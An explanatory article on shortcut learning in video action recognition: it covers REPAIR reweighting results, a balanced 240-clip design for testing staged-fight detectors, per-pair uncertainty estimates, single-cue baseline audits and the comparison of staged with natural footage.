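V = 1 − [ Σ wᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) ] / [ Σ wᵢ log p′(yᵢ) ]

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of clip *i*, *P* is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct action, and *p′* is that action's weighted share of the data. *V* is 0 if static features predict no better than the label frequencies, and 1 if they determine the label.

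In the red-jacket example, the jacket predicts the right action in 90 clips and the wrong one in 10. Giving each of the 10 exceptions nine times the weight of each other clip makes the jacket useless as a clue. But the weighted collection then provides only about as much statistical information as 36 equally weighted clips, because so much depends on the 10 exceptions. If every fighter wore red and nobody else did, there would be no exceptions to give more weight, and the developers would have to film some.

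The researchers measured how much action models depend on static features by comparing accuracy on the highest-weighted clips with accuracy on random sets of the same size. The table shows the average drop in percentage points when they kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the clips.

| Dataset | C2D (separate frames) | TSN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 21.3 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| HMDB51 | 23.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
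| Kinetics | 14.6 | 14.6 | 12.8 |

The choice of clips also changed which model looked best. C2D beat TSN on the full UCF101, but TSN won when only half or a quarter of the clips remained.

C2D's large drop may be partly due to how the test set was made. C2D is a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs, and *REPAIR* used the same kind of network to decide which clips were too easy. The procedure therefore removes the clips that C2D classifies most easily. It also reweights the training and test sets together, so a score can fall because the remaining test clips are blurry or ambiguous.

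A test on another dataset avoids this last problem. The researchers trained I3D on 12 Kinetics actions and tested it on the same actions in HMDB51, which they left unchanged. Mean average precision rose from 61.5 with all the training clips to between 63.1 and 63.5 with the reduced sets. A gain from less training data is encouraging, but its small size suggests that reweighting can't replace better recording.

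### A design with 240 clips

Suppose a team wants to test whether a model can recognise a staged fight between people it hasn't seen. It recruits 20 volunteers and forms 10 pairs, with nobody in two pairs. Each pair performs four activities (fight, play-fight, hug and walk past each other) in three rooms and two sets of clothes:

10 pairs × 4 activities × 3 rooms × 2 sets of clothes = 240 clips

Each pair appears once in every combination of activity, room and clothes, so all four activities are equally likely for any given pair, room and clothes. This blocks both the Anna and Ben shortcut and the simpler red-jacket one.

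If the fight is always filmed last, flushed faces and untidy hair will predict it, so the team should randomise the order of activities for each pair. The team should also leave any safety mats on the floor for all four activities and start every clip with the two people standing the same distance apart.

The team divides the pairs into five folds of two pairs, or 48 clips, each. Each round tests on one fold and trains on the other 192 clips, so every clip is tested once over five rounds. Each person must belong to only one pair, because otherwise someone in the test clips could also appear in the training data. In the SBU recordings, seven people form 13 pairs, so holding out one pair leaves at least one of its members in the training data.

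These folds test new people in familiar rooms. To test new people in a new room, the team can also hold out a room, training on 128 clips and testing on 16. Covering every combination of fold and room takes 15 training runs.

The full set of combinations also lets the team create a shortcut on purpose. The team trains one network on 96 clips in which people wear the first set of clothes for fights and the second set for everything else, and another on 96 clips with the clothes evenly mixed. It then tests both networks on the held-out pairs with the clothes reversed. If the first network does much worse, it has learned to use the clothes to identify fights.

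### Ten pairs, not 240 clips

The 24 clips of one pair aren't independent. If a model misclassifies a pair's clips because of how the two people grapple, it will probably do so in all three rooms. The team should therefore calculate an accuracy for each pair and estimate the uncertainty from those ten numbers.

Suppose that, across the ten pairs, a model gets 22, 21, 20, 20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 14 and 13 of each pair's 24 clips right. Its overall accuracy is 180 of 240, or 75%. The standard deviation between pairs is 12.4 points, so the standard error is 12.4 / √10, or 3.9 points. With ten pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, from about 66% to 84%. Treating the clips as independent would give about 70% to 80%, which is too narrow. Even the wider interval is approximate, because the five trained networks share most of their training data.

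More clips of the same pairs help only a little. If accuracy varies between pairs with standard deviation σ_p, and single clips add random variation σ_c, the standard error for *n* pairs with *m* clips each is

√( σ_p² / n + σ_c² / (n · m) )

If σ_p is 10 points and σ_c is 42, the standard error for 240 clips is 5.2 points with 5 pairs, 4.2 with 10 and 3.5 with 20. A team limited to 240 clips would do better to film 20 pairs in one set of clothes each, unless it needs the clothing test.

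### Auditing the result

A balanced plan can still go wrong on the day of filming. Single-cue baselines, which are simple models that receive only one kind of evidence, can reveal this. For the 240 clips, the team should run at least these:

| Input | What it could give away | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Room, clothes and filming order, from the records | Mistakes in the plan | 25% |
| Empty room, filmed just before each clip | Changed lighting, moved furniture | 25% |
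| First frame, with both people standing apart | Clothes, build, facial expression | 25% |
| Middle frame | Posture, as well as appearance | Above 25% |
| All frames in random order | A series of postures | Above 25% |
| Skeletons or optical flow | Movement with little appearance | Above 25% |

A score well above 25% in the first three rows points to a fault in the recording. A high score in the fourth row may be legitimate, because a raised fist is part of fighting. But if the fourth-row score is high, a high score on the full video can't by itself show that the model uses movement.

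The whole audit works best from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

1. Count how often each label occurs with each person, place, camera and source, and with combinations of them.
2. Search for clips from the same recording on both sides of the split.
3. Run the single-cue baselines.
4. Train the full model and measure what it loses in a new session and with new people, using the three-part test described earlier.
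5. Change one cue at a time, such as the clothes, and see whether the answers change.
6. Film or reweight clips to fix any fault, then repeat the audit with people who took no part in the first round.

The first two checks don't need a trained action model, so developers can run them during filming and fill any gaps before the volunteers leave.

### Do staged clips say anything about real fights?

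One objection is that a balanced, staged dataset tests models under conditions that never occur. Volunteers avoid hitting each other hard, everyone is well lit, and a quarter of the clips contain a fight. In real footage, fights are rare, and the place and the crowd provide useful information.

The NTU results support this objection. The SlowOnly network trained on NTU alone recognised 95% of staged actions by people it hadn't seen in training, but only 40% of actions in YouTube videos. Good performance on balanced recordings therefore doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere.

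Natural footage can't show why a fight detector succeeds, because the place, the people and the movement all vary together. It is best to use two test sets, one natural and one balanced, and report their results separately. The natural set would be continuous footage from the cameras where the detector will run, with fights as rare as they really are. It would measure the share of fights found and the number of false alarms per day. The balanced set would show which cues the detector relies on. *Action Recognition* (2017) used an early example of a second test set. It tested UCF101-trained networks on about 20 videos for each of 11 actions, filmed against unusual backgrounds.

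Averaging the results from the natural and balanced sets would hide which detector suits which place. Suppose one detector finds 90% of fights in the natural set and 40% in the balanced set, while another finds 75% in both, with equal numbers of false alarms. The first is better for the cameras that supplied the natural footage, but the second is safer for a town with different streets and people.

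The result on natural footage will often be the less certain of the two. If a year of footage contains 30 separate fights and the detector finds 24 of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, however many hours the cameras recorded.
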